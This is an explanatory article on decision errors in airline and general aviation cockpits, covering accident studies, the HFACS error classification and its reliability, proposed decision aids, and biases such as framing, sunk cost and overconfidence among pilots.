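# Human error in aviation decision making and the division of judgement between pilots and machines

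## What counts as a decision error in the cockpit

Aviation decision making means working out what is happening to a flight and choosing what to do about it. A decision error is a faulty choice of what to do, as opposed to a sound choice badly carried out. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied such errors for decades, partly because they appear so often in accident reports and partly because they are puzzling, since the people who make them are usually trained and experienced and face the same danger as everyone else on board.

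### Who decides on an airline flight

Two pilots sit at the controls. The captain is in command and the first officer is second in command. One of them flies while the other, the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments and the flying pilot and speaks up if something is wrong. Crews commonly swap these duties from one flight to the next, so the captain is often monitoring. On the ground, an airline dispatcher plans the flight with the captain, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

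US regulations, set out in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), divide decisions about a scheduled flight between the captain and the dispatcher. The eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. Once it is under way, the dispatcher follows its progress and the captain commands. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision must tell the captain and find out what the captain has decided, and may act alone only when unable to reach the aircraft. Under *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, a scheduled flight normally needs a dispatcher's authorisation to start. The captain may not continue towards an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher believes the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain sees no safer course. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of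 the pilot in command* gives the captain final authority over the operation of the aircraft and permission to break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

The controller's first duty is to keep aircraft separated and to warn pilots of danger from terrain or traffic. According to *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pilots comply promptly with a controller's clearance except in an emergency, and ask for a different one if they think it unsafe. The two jobs are designed to overlap so that one person can make up for the other's failure. Airlines also have an interest in pilots' decisions. An FAA circular mentions that accident investigators wanted the regulator to tell airlines to stop suggesting that crews continue a flight to keep to schedule.

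Several decisions come up often in this field, including whether to go around, which means abandoning an approach to landing and climbing away. On an instrument approach this is also called a missed approach. Pilots must fly one if they reach a set height, called the decision height, without seeing enough of the runway, if they judge that they cannot land safely, or if the controller tells them to. Airlines add their own checkpoints. At 500 feet above the ground, for example, the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must all be within limits. If they are not, the approach is "unstabilised" and the crew should go around. Afterwards the crew can try again, wait for better weather or fly to another airport.

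A diversion is a flight to an airport other than the planned destination. For a domestic flight on instruments, the dispatcher must name at least one alternate airport in advance unless the forecast for the destination is good, so a diversion is normally possible. It uses extra fuel, causes missed connections, and may leave everyone on board spending the night in a hotel.

In a rejected takeoff the crew stops on the runway after starting the takeoff run. V1 is the speed beyond which they can no longer count on stopping before the runway ends. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides on the website of the UN's civil aviation agency, gives fewer acceptable reasons for stopping as the aircraft accelerates. A strange noise or a burst tyre is enough at low speed, but at high speed the crew should stop only for an engine failure, a fire or an aircraft that is unsafe to fly. After V1 they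 are supposed to continue the takeoff. This is about as close as cockpit decisions come to having an answer fixed beforehand, whereas the decision to divert has no such answer.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists separate errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. A slip is an action not done as intended, as when a pilot means to set the flaps for takeoff but moves the wrong lever. A lapse is a forgotten step, as when someone interrupts the pilot, who then forgets to set the flaps. A mistake is an action done as intended but based on a wrong plan. A captain makes a mistake if he concludes that there is time to land before a storm arrives when the evidence available to him suggests otherwise, even if he flies the approach well.

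Decision errors are normally classed as mistakes. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, describe them as errors of intention, in which the pilot acts on his understanding of the situation, but what he knew or how he reached the decision was at fault. The boundary with memory lapses is somewhat unclear, since a pilot may pass over a good option because it never came to mind. Orasanu and Martin still count this as a decision error because the choice itself was wrong.

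The distinction between lapses and mistakes matters in practice because mistakes are harder for anyone else to catch. A checklist exposes a lapse quickly, since both pilots already agree on how the flaps should be set. A captain who has made a mistake, however, is doing what he meant to do. *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA from the US accident investigators at the NTSB, points out that the first officer then has to decide that the captain's judgement is faulty and pick a moment to say so. He may also worry that the captain will hear a challenge to his authority. It is much easier to point out that nobody has switched on the transponder (the device that identifies the aircraft to radar).

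### The 1994 accident study

That letter summarised *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Much of the later research on cockpit decisions relies on the study's figures. Larger US airline aircraft had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990, and the NTSB conducted major investigations of 75 of them. The review covers the 37 of those 75 in which the NTSB named the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor, although one of the 37 was strictly an "incident".

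The study manager went through the 37 files and listed every discrete error, counting any case where a crew member did something he should not have done, did something inadequately, or failed to do something he should have. The Board sorted the resulting 302 errors, between 3 and 19 per accident, into nine types. Procedural errors, such as skipped callouts and checklists, were the most common (73), followed by failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error (70) and "tactical decision" errors (51).

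The Board defined a tactical decision error as improper decision making, failing to change course of action in response to a signal to do so, or failing to heed a warning that suggested a change. One of its examples is starting a rejected takeoff above V1. The 51 tactical decision errors occurred in 25 of the 37 accidents. Captains made 49 of them, and in 44 cases the captain was also flying. Of those 44, 26 were errors of omission, including 16 failures to go around in 10 accidents. Colleagues failed to challenge 28 of the 51 errors. Typically, then, a captain at the controls continues an approach while the first officer says nothing. Researchers later called continuing in this way "plan continuation error".

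Tactical decision errors played a part in 25 of the 37 accidents, or about two-thirds. The Board chose only accidents in which it had already blamed the crew, so this proportion can't be applied to accidents in general. The 25 accidents are a third of the 75 major investigations, but nobody searched the other 38 for decision errors. The study also had no comparison group of flights that ended well. None of the 37 aircraft had the computerised "glass cockpit" displays that were then coming into service, so the study contains no evidence about crews working with highly automated aircraft.

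The Board did not count errors of perception, memory or reasoning themselves, because they rarely leave a trace in the wreckage. The 51 "decision errors" are therefore things that crews did or failed to do. They show that a captain continued a descent, for example, but give little evidence of what he was thinking. Most were omissions, partly because of how the reviewers worded them. When an accident report blamed a pilot for continuing a descent, their rule was to reword this as a failure to go around.

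The definition also depends on there having been a signal to change plan. But in an appendix, the NTSB lists variables that its staff could not measure objectively from the files, including whether the situation presented cues to change the plan, how clear the outside cues were, and what the crew member believed was happening. The 51 judgements may still be right, and some of the signals were surely blatant, but the study cannot separate crews that ignored a clear warning from crews that had an ambiguous one.

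### Why a bad decision is hard to identify

Orasanu and Martin give two reasons why this problem is hard to avoid. The first is that decisions often have no clear standard of correctness. For example, a crew may have to decide whether to land with a fault in non-critical equipment, or whether to choose an alternate airport with a maintenance hangar or one with onward connections for the passengers.

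There is some evidence that professionals disagree about such things. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, gave airline pilots two unfolding scenarios and asked them to think aloud. In one, a flight already four hours late is ready to take off with possible windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction that is most dangerous close to the ground, where the crew has little height in which to recover. In the other, bad weather is delaying an arrival on Christmas Eve, with an airport curfew approaching and fuel to consider. In the first scenario 64% of the pilots would take off, and in the second 66% would divert. Only 41% were consistently cautious or consistently bold across the two, and captains chose no differently from first officers.

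The takeoff case is more telling because pilots drew opposite conclusions from the same information. Reports from the runway showed aircraft losing varying amounts of airspeed. Pilots who wanted to go took the smaller recent losses as a sign of improving weather, while those who wanted to wait took the variation itself as a sign of unstable winds. Orasanu and colleagues conclude that there was no single correct interpretation and no best option. That is a bit too strong, because the disagreement shows that pilots have no agreed standard, but one group may still have read the wind correctly. Without an agreed standard, though, it is hard to label either decision an error.

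The second difficulty is that the outcome depends only loosely on the quality of the decision. Orasanu and Martin's example is again windshear: one aircraft lands safely, and the next one, in the same conditions, is caught by the windshear. Backup systems can prevent a poor decision from ending badly, and even an excellent decision can fail because of events that follow it.

Suppose that windshear catches one landing in fifty in a certain kind of weather, and that fifty crews see the same reports, reason in the same way and continue. Forty-nine land safely, and no investigator hears about them. The fiftieth crashes, and investigators record a tactical decision error. But all fifty crews made the same decision, so if it was an error for one, it was an error for all. At odds of one in fifty it was plainly wrong, and the safe landings are misleading because those crews may well come away more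 confident than before. If the odds were one in ten million, continuing would have been reasonable and the crew that crashed would have been unlucky. An accident file doesn't record these odds, and Orasanu and Martin acknowledge in a footnote that nobody knows how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances and came to no harm.

Their solution is to judge how the crew made the decision, regardless of the result. This is sensible, but they took their examples of faulty process from accident reports, which were written because the flights had ended badly. They concede that it was not known whether an observer could pick out the same faults on a flight that ended well.

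Neither difficulty applies equally to every case. Half of the 16 missed go-arounds in the Board's study involved unstabilised approaches, for which the airline had already set limits, so a reviewer can call them errors without knowing about the crash. Errors are harder to identify where no such limit exists.

### Four views of error

Researchers take four main views of decision error. Some, like Orasanu and Martin, hold that errors can be sorted by the mental step that failed. Others trace them to bias, meaning systematic distortions in how people weigh evidence and risk. A third group notes that experienced pilots mostly recognise a type of situation and take the first response that will work, and it regards errors as occasional failures of this normally sound method. *Naturalistic Decision Making in Aviation Environments* (Simpson, 2001) reviews this way of deciding in aviation. The last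 group, which includes the safety researcher David Woods, argues that "error" is a judgement people make once they know how the flight ended.

Anyone designing a machine to share these decisions has to assume one of these views, knowingly or not. If errors come from identifiable steps, the designer can find the weak step and support it, for example by giving a clearer picture of the weather to crews who misread it. If errors come from bias, a machine that recommends a choice might counteract it. On the third view, such a recommendation could interfere with the recognition that experts rely on, and the machine would do better to supply the cues they look for. If the fourth view is right, a designer who treats accident reports as a catalogue of wrong choices builds the investigators' hindsight into the machine.

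The designer of a machine to advise pilots in the windshear scenario would have had no agreed right answer to test it against. Advice to wait would have contradicted 64% of the airline pilots in that experiment, and advice to take off would have contradicted most of the rest.

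## Sorting errors by the step of thinking that failed

A crew that takes off into windshear may have misread the reports from the runway, read them correctly but underrated the danger, or seen the danger but never thought of waiting. Each fault needs a different remedy. A clearer weather display, for example, would do little for a crew that understood the weather but never thought of waiting. The main argument for sorting errors by the mental step that failed is that investigators can then see what to fix.

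Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, argue for sorting errors this way by comparing human error with mechanical failure. When a part breaks, engineers examine the wreckage, test the metal and record the cause in a well-organised database. Analysts can then see which failures recur, and regulators and manufacturers pay for research into those. They credit this process with a marked fall in purely mechanical accidents over the previous 40 years. Accidents involving human error fell much more slowly, which they blame on databases that described human error in vague terms and left safety programmes to follow intuition and fashion. The comparison makes their remedy look a little more promising than it is, since engineers can put a cracked bolt under a microscope but can't examine a captain's reasoning that way. But they are right that safety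 programmes can't target problems the records don't describe.

### Levels of performance and types of error

Most error schemes in aviation draw on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill-based level, practised actions such as scanning the instruments need little conscious thought. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored "if X, then do Y" rule. At the knowledge-based level, no stored rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. This is slow and takes effort, and an emergency seldom leaves time for it.

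The British psychologist James Reason attached types of error to these levels in his book *Human Error* (1990). Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level. Mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based. A crew that takes the shaking of a stall for the shaking of excessive speed, and slows down, makes a rule-based mistake, because it applies a good rule to the wrong problem. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no rule to misapply and reasons badly, often from an incomplete picture of the situation. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that researchers still use Reason's types widely. Researchers do not always use them consistently, however. The 2025 review counts lapses as failures of planning, whereas Reason counted a forgotten step as a failure to carry out a plan.

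To be worth having, these types should predict something useful, such as who will notice the error. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, examined this using incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of reports by pilots and others. Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most cases air traffic control had to step in before the incident became an accident. Many lapses followed a distraction or competing demands in the cockpit. Mistakes often arose because pilots and controllers misunderstood each other about a clearance. These causes suggest different remedies, which supports separating the two types.

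Slips were rare in the reports, and Alexander thinks this is because pilots notice and correct them before anything worth reporting happens. That is plausible, but the database can't confirm it because it contains only reported errors. It may also overstate the share of errors that controllers caught, since pilots have an obvious reason to report an error that a controller has already seen.

### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

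Reason also argued that a pilot's error alone seldom causes an accident. In his "Swiss cheese" model, an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are latent, meaning they exist long before anyone notices them. For instance, an airline may cut its training budget years before one of its crews meets an emergency it never practised.

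Scott Shappell, then at the FAA, and Douglas Wiegmann of the University of Illinois liked the model but complained that it never defined the holes. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000), they set out to define them. They developed the first version of the system, known as HFACS, from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from the army, the air force and civilian agencies. It has four levels and, in its later form, 19 categories.

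The level furthest from the cockpit is organisational influences, such as budgets and working climate. The second is unsafe supervision. Shappell and Wiegmann give the example of a supervisor who pairs two inexperienced pilots and sends them into known bad weather at night. The third level, preconditions for unsafe acts, includes fatigue, illness and poor coordination within the crew. The last level is the unsafe acts themselves, which are either errors or violations. Violations are wilful breaches of the rules, either habitual or exceptional. Errors may be skill-based, perceptual (such as misjudging height at night) or decision errors.

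Shappell and Wiegmann define a decision error as intentional behaviour that goes as planned, but the plan is inadequate or inappropriate for the situation. They divide these errors into wrong procedures (which correspond to rule-based mistakes), poor choices among several options, and failures to solve a problem that has no procedure. In their example of a choice, a pilot flying home after a week away meets a line of thunderstorms. He can fly around it, land elsewhere and wait, or try to fly through it.

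Decision errors and violations are hard to separate. A pilot who knowingly flies into cloud when he is only allowed to fly in clear weather has made a bad decision, but HFACS coders record it as a violation. Among commuter accidents at night or in poor weather, *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) lists "flight into known adverse weather" 11 times as a decision error and 10 times as a violation. It may be right for the label to depend on whether the pilot was breaking a rule, but for someone designing a weather display, the two could easily be the same problem.

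The FAA published three large HFACS counts of US accidents. The 2001 and 2006 reports cover commercial flights, and *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues, 2005) covers general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying. Each percentage below is the share of accidents with at least one error of that type, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

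| Unsafe act | Wiegmann and Shappell: 119 scheduled airline and commuter accidents, 1990–1996 | Shappell and colleagues: 1,020 airline, commuter and air taxi accidents, 1990–2002 | Wiegmann and colleagues: 14,436 general aviation accidents, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 60.5% | 56.5% | 79.2% |
| Decision error | 28.6% | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| Violation | 26.9% | 23.1% | 13.7% |
| Perceptual error | 14.3% | 6.5% | 5.7% |

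Skill-based errors are the most common type in all three counts, but only by a small margin for the larger airlines. Of the 181 larger-airline accidents in the 2006 report, 42.5% involved a skill-based error and 39.2% a decision error. For general aviation, the coders also recorded which human error happened first in each accident. It was a skill-based error in 61% of accidents and a decision error in about 19%, so most loss-of-control errors did not simply follow from a bad decision. The most common general aviation decision errors were poor planning in flight (18%), poor planning on the ground and poor fuel management (about 9% each).

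These shares are far below the two-thirds in the NTSB's 1994 study. Part of the difference must come from how the researchers counted. The NTSB listed about eight errors per accident, whereas the FAA's coders could sort only the causes that the NTSB had already named, which came to fewer than three per accident in the 2001 report. So neither figure can be taken as the true share of accidents that involve bad decisions.

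The same restriction affects the upper levels of HFACS. Coders found a supervisory or organisational cause in only 16% of the 119 accidents, and they never used the category for organisational climate. Wiegmann and Shappell suggest that these causes may matter less in airline accidents than Reason's model implies, or that investigators may rarely look for them, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

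HFACS made it possible to check whether remedies were working. Airlines and the FAA had spent heavily on training in crew coordination and decision making, yet the rate of accidents involving these failures stayed about level from 1990 to 1996. Wiegmann and Shappell suspect that the courses drew their lessons from single accidents and neglected the causes that many accidents share. HFACS is still used, and *An Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents* (2025) applies it to 57 US airline accidents from 2020 to 2024.

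### How far coders agree

Such counts mean little unless two people who read the same accident report choose the same category. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that coders agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. For the 119 commercial accidents, an aviation psychologist and a commercially rated pilot coded every cause separately and reached a kappa of 0.71, which researchers conventionally call good. The 2005 and 2006 reports give only raw agreement, which was more than 85% between pairs of trained pilots. This may not be a better result, because raw agreement includes matches that occur by chance. In the general aviation count, about two-thirds of all the coded causes were skill-based errors,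 so two coders picking categories at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. Agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70, almost the same as in the earlier study.

O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, gave coders a harder test. The coders were 123 US Navy and Marine Corps aviators training as safety officers. They coded an account of a real aeroplane or helicopter accident using the US military's version of HFACS, which adds 147 detailed codes called nanocodes. O'Connor's measure of agreement also runs from 0 to 1, and he counted 0.6 as substantial agreement. That is a demanding threshold for a yes-or-no judgement, because nearly nine in ten coders have to give the same answer.

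The average for the judgement and decision codes was 0.31 in the aeroplane case and 0.53 in the helicopter case. Across the two accidents, at least half the coders chose the same code 17 times, but none of those codes reached 0.6. In the aeroplane case, only half the coders recorded that someone had ignored a caution or warning. The aviators agreed mainly on which codes were irrelevant to the accident.

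These results started a dispute. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), a safety specialist at the US Air Force, objected in a letter to the journal that only six of the papers specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those six found HFACS unreliable. He wrote that the reviewers had counted three of the five as favourable by relying on overall agreement figures that came from coders rejecting codes that plainly did not apply.

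In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell said that nanocodes "are not HFACS" but additions that each organisation makes for its own purposes. He blamed poor results on untrained coders, on tests with too few accidents, and on studies that made coders find the causes before sorting them. He also cited a later study in which trained coders reached acceptable agreement.

The reply answers O'Connor's results fairly well, but the later study helps Shappell less than he suggests. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, a dissertation that Shappell co-supervised, Ergai (2013) had 125 coders sort 95 causes from real reports. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues describe the coders in a journal article of the same title as safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops. Agreement was acceptable overall but fell below the minimum for five of the 19 categories,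 including skill-based error and decision error, the two categories compared in the FAA's main finding.

Coders can roughly agree on broad categories, but a designer who learns that 30% of accidents involved a decision error still doesn't know what to build. A finding that crews misjudged risk would be more useful, but O'Connor's coders disagreed on that kind of detail. Better training might reduce this disagreement, as Ergai proposes. But even perfect agreement would only show that coders read an accident report the same way, and the report may be wrong about what the pilot was thinking.

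### Orasanu and Martin's scheme

Orasanu and Martin divide a pilot's decision making into two steps. The first is situation assessment, in which the pilot defines the problem and judges the risk and the time available. The second is choosing a course of action. A pilot can assess the situation wrongly and so solve the wrong problem, or assess it correctly and still choose badly.

Assessment can go wrong in three ways, which these invented cases illustrate.

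- **Cues:** A crew sees the oil reading for one engine falling and blames a faulty gauge, because the same gauge gave trouble last week. In fact the engine is leaking oil.
- **Risk:** A crew correctly sees a thunderstorm beside the approach path but rates the danger as slight, having landed next to such storms many times.
- **Time:** After both generators fail, a crew heads for an airport 50 minutes away. The battery that now powers the instruments will last for 30.

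For errors in choosing a course of action, Orasanu and Martin build on Rasmussen and distinguish three kinds of decision. In a rule-based decision, there is one prescribed response. The pilot may not know it, may fail to recall it, or may have a reason not to apply it in the circumstances. In a choice decision, there are several legitimate options. The pilot may think of only one, overlook a constraint, or fail to imagine how each would turn out. In a creative decision, no suitable option exists and the pilot has to invent one, perhaps by analogy with a similar problem.

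- **Rule-based:** A charter pilot sees frost on the wings and knows that it is frost. The prescribed response is to have it removed before takeoff, but he learned to fly in a hot country and the rule does not come to mind.
- **Choice:** Fog closes the destination. The captain diverts to the airport he knows best without considering a nearer one where engineers could repair a faulty radio. He lands safely.
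- **Creative:** A jammed control prevents an aircraft from turning right, and no checklist covers the fault. The crew reaches the runway by a long series of left turns and damages the landing gear on touchdown. An engineer later works out that uneven engine power would have turned the aircraft to the right.

Orasanu and Martin are most confident about calling something an error when it lies in the assessment of the problem, because the problem in principle has a correct description, such as that the engine was leaking oil or that the battery had 30 minutes left. They say the same of risk, but this is more doubtful. Investigators can establish afterwards where the storm was, but they can less easily establish how likely disaster had been, and the airline pilots in the windshear experiment could not agree on that likelihood beforehand.

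A reviewer's confidence in identifying an error falls from one kind of decision to the next. The frosty takeoff broke a rule, so the reviewer can say that the pilot was wrong. No rule settles the captain's choice of airport, so the reviewer can criticise only the process, in this case that the captain ignored a readily available option. The crew with the jammed control had no such option. Orasanu and Martin would count any solution that met the goal and the main constraints as a success, even if somebody later thought of a better one. The crew might have made an error only if it did nothing.

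Process faults are hard to establish in practice. A cockpit voice recording contains the options that the pilots discussed but not those that the captain weighed in silence. Orasanu and Martin count only process faults as errors in choice decisions, so investigators will often be unable to observe these errors. They also report no test of whether independent coders agree when using their scheme.

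Orasanu and Martin find support in work by the psychologist Gary Klein, whose model of how experts recognise situations became central to this field. Klein examined decision errors in several occupations and found three sources: lack of experience, lack of information, and failure to imagine how an action would turn out. Orasanu and Martin link lack of experience mainly to faulty assessment, and failure to imagine the outcome to faulty choice. The fit is loose, since inexperience can also leave a pilot with fewer options to choose from. They also admit that a pilot who only lacked information made no error of thinking.

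### Classifying the situation as well as the thought

That last concession matters for deciding what to fix, because it places some of the fault outside the pilot's thinking. Plant and Stanton, in *The development of the Schema-Action-World (SAW) taxonomy for understanding decision making*, tried to cover both the pilot's thinking and what lies outside it. They began with the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which people's existing knowledge guides what they look for and do, and what they then find changes that knowledge.

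Plant and Stanton interviewed 20 helicopter pilots, each about a demanding incident in which the pilot had been the main decision maker. They split the transcripts into 904 short segments and sorted these into 28 categories. Six categories cover the pilot's knowledge, such as direct experience, training and things learned from other people. Eleven cover actions, including flying the aircraft, diagnosing a fault, assessing the situation, deciding, and doing nothing. The other eleven cover the world, such as the weather, location, displays, physical cues and absent information. Knowledge accounted for 15% of the segments, actions for 43% and the world for 42%. When explaining their own decisions, the pilots therefore talked about circumstances much more than one would expect from a label such as "decision error".

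The scheme has no category for error, so it can show what a pilot was dealing with but not whether he chose badly. It also relies on the memories of pilots who survived their incidents. It can still help designers by showing which topics were more prominent when pilots talked about the stage at which they made their decisions. Missing information was among them, along with location, displays and the state of the aircraft.

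Plant and Stanton had three other people recode 200 of the segments. Agreement with the original coding was 87% for knowledge and 82% for the world, but only 73% for actions, below their threshold of 80%. Most of the disagreement over actions came from a category called "mental action", for thoughts that nobody could observe. Coders found these the hardest to classify, even with the pilots' own accounts in front of them. Plant and Stanton replaced the category with "situation assessment" and recoded the segments, and agreement rose to 84%. The change was sensible, but they made it with the help of the same coders and did not correct these figures for chance agreement.

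### From types of error to decision aids

Orasanu and Martin used their scheme to suggest aids for pilots. They expected the largest gains from better situation assessment, because crews in the accidents they had studied often did not recognise that they needed to change plan. Displays should combine related information and show trends. In the invented oil case, a graph of steady loss over 20 minutes would be harder to dismiss as a faulty gauge than a single low reading. Weather displays should highlight what matters in the current phase of flight. Training could also help by giving pilots more examples to compare with their current situation.

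Aids could also estimate risk and the time left. Some displays already showed a little information about risk, such as colours for the severity of weather and warnings of nearby traffic. Aids might also predict when the battery will run out, when fuel will become critical or when a storm will arrive. Orasanu and Martin concede that both estimates are difficult to produce because they depend so much on circumstances. For example, an estimate that the battery will last 30 minutes would need to allow for the equipment that the crew was about to switch off.

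To help the crew choose a course of action, an aid could present the options, the constraints on each and the likely outcomes. Flight manuals already do part of this for certain kinds of engine trouble, setting out when to shut the engine down, reduce it to idle or leave it running. An aid might also prompt the crew to consider other options and the drawbacks of the one they prefer before acting. "What if" tools would let pilots trace where a plan might lead, including the worst case, before committing to it. Since people are poor at combining numerical probabilities, Orasanu and Martin recommend showing likelihoods as graphics.

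These proposals follow sensibly from the scheme, but Orasanu and Martin offer no trial showing that crews would decide better with them. They also warn that the aids may change how pilots behave. One theory holds that people given a safety measure take more risks until the danger is back at its old level. Orasanu and Martin reject the strong version of this theory, partly because people cannot calculate risk that precisely. But they accept anecdotal evidence that pilots, like drivers with seat belts, sometimes use new equipment to push closer to the limits. They mention the crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show at Habsheim in France as a possible example.

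A new aid may change which options pilots consider, or how much weight they give to each, even if it doesn't make them more reckless. For instance, a crew with a reliable estimate of battery life might stop keeping its own rough count and be unprepared when the estimate is wrong. Orasanu and Martin therefore call pilot decision error a "moving target" that researchers will have to redefine as the field advances.

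## Explaining errors by bias and attitude

A pilot can read the weather correctly, know all the options and still weigh them badly. Behavioural decision research, which grew out of experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s, holds that people make such errors in predictable ways. They make most decisions using mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are quick and usually work. Biases arise when a shortcut leads most people wrong in the same direction.

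Pilots' errors are easier to prepare for when they tend to lean one way than when they are random, and O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) argue in *VFR Into IMC Through the Lens of Behavioral Economics* that aviation rules and training should allow for such one-sided errors. There is little reason to expect professional experience to cure a bias. In *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, Walmsley (2016) describes an experiment in which estate agents visited and valued properties whose listed prices the researchers had secretly raised or lowered by 12%. The valuations moved with the listed prices, even though the agents had done the same job hundreds of times.

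Most of the research on pilots concerns private flyers who continue from clear air into cloud. A pilot without instrument training has to stay where he can see, because in cloud he can quickly lose control or hit a hill. *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000) reports that such flights accounted for 2.5% of US general aviation accidents from 1990 to 1997 but about 11% of the deaths.

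### Framing a diversion as a loss

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. *Changing tracks* (2025), a study of how travellers choose between plane and train, notes that other researchers have repeated the result many times.

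The leading explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. Their choices can therefore depend on which starting point they use.

Suppose a pilot flying home in a hired aircraft meets lowering cloud. If he diverts now, he will pay $300 for a hotel and a taxi. If he presses on, he has an even chance of getting home at no extra cost and the same chance of having to turn back later and pay $640 for extra fuel, a hotel and a late fee.

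Expected cost of diverting = $300

Expected cost of pressing on = (0.5 × $0) + (0.5 × $640) = $320

Suppose a pilot can divert, which costs $300, or press on, which has an even chance of costing $640 or nothing. Diverting is $20 cheaper on average. Suppose also that the strength of his feeling about a sum of money grows with its square root, a rough approximation of the curve in prospect theory. If he compares both options with getting home tonight at no extra cost, both are losses. Losing $300 for certain feels like 17.3 units of pain, while an even chance of losing $640 feels like 12.6, so he presses on. If he instead compares them with being $640 out of pocket, both are gains. Diverting saves $340 for certain, which feels like 18.4 units of pleasure, while pressing on offers an even chance of saving $640, which feels like 12.6, so he diverts, even though the costs and probabilities are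 the same.

The example leaves out the risk of a crash. If pressing on also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, which the pilot counted as a $5 million loss, its expected cost would rise by $5,000 and diverting would be far cheaper. Prospect theory explains pressing on less well in this case, because it also holds that people overweight small probabilities, which should make pilots more likely to divert. Framing therefore best explains pressing on when the pilot is thinking about the hotel bill and hardly at all about a crash.

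Orasanu and colleagues asked pilots at a major US airline what came to mind when they thought about risk, and 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But the same pilots reported that economic risks and delays came up more often in their actual decisions, so captains get much more practice at weighing missed connections than at weighing the risk of a crash.

The best-known test of framing in pilots is a 1995 experiment by David O'Hare and Smitheram on "pressing on" into deteriorating conditions. They asked pilots whether they would continue a hypothetical cross-country flight into worsening weather, and varied how they described the alternatives. Wiegmann and Goh report that pilots were less likely to continue when the wording encouraged them to see diverting as a gain and flying into the weather as a loss. The effect did not appear when pilots framed the choice in their own way. O'Hare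 and Smitheram also asked how much eight personal and social considerations had mattered, and pilots gave more weight to those about themselves than to those about other people.

The experiment is good evidence that wording can sway a pilot, but much weaker evidence that framing explains why pilots press on in real flights, where nobody words the alternatives for them. Pilots in a paper exercise also don't have to fly the aircraft while they decide.

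### Sunk cost

The sunk cost effect is a tendency to continue with something because one has already put time, money or effort into it. A pilot who has flown for two hours can't get those hours back by continuing, so they should not affect his decision. If they do, we would expect pilots to take more risks late in a flight than early on.

O'Hare and Owen, in *Cross-Country VFR Accidents*, looked for this pattern in 77 crashes in New Zealand between 1988 and 2000. They compared weather crashes with crashes that followed a sudden failure, usually of an engine, because a pilot's eagerness to get home does not cause such failures. On average, the 28 weather crashes happened 78% of the way to the destination, compared with 60% for the 31 crashes after sudden failures and 47% for 14 crashes from loss of control or collision. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) similarly found that the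 chance of a pilot on a visual flight entering cloud was highest in the last 20% of the flight distance.

Both findings fit a sunk cost explanation, but they also fit others. O'Hare and Owen didn't know when the pilots had first met bad weather, or whether they had continued deliberately. A pilot who considers only the rest of the flight may also have better reasons to continue near the end. If the destination is ten minutes away and the nearest alternative is an hour back, turning round may mean more time in bad weather. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) also found that pilots in a simulator flew longer into bad weather when they met it early, the reverse of what sunk cost predicts.

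### Overconfidence

Wiegmann and Goh put 32 trainee and newly licensed pilots in a simulator for a solo cross-country flight. After about 45 minutes, visibility fell from five miles to two and the cloud dropped below the legal minimum for visual flight. The pilots had five minutes to decide whether to divert. Ten did, and 22 continued.

Before and after the flight, the pilots rated their skill and judgement against the average pilot on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as average. Those who continued averaged 4.64 and those who diverted averaged 4.25, although the groups did not differ reliably in flying experience. Pilots who continued also thought weather was a less likely cause of accidents. These results fit the idea that people continue because they overrate their ability to cope. Orasanu and colleagues also suggest this as a cause of plan continuation errors among airline crews.

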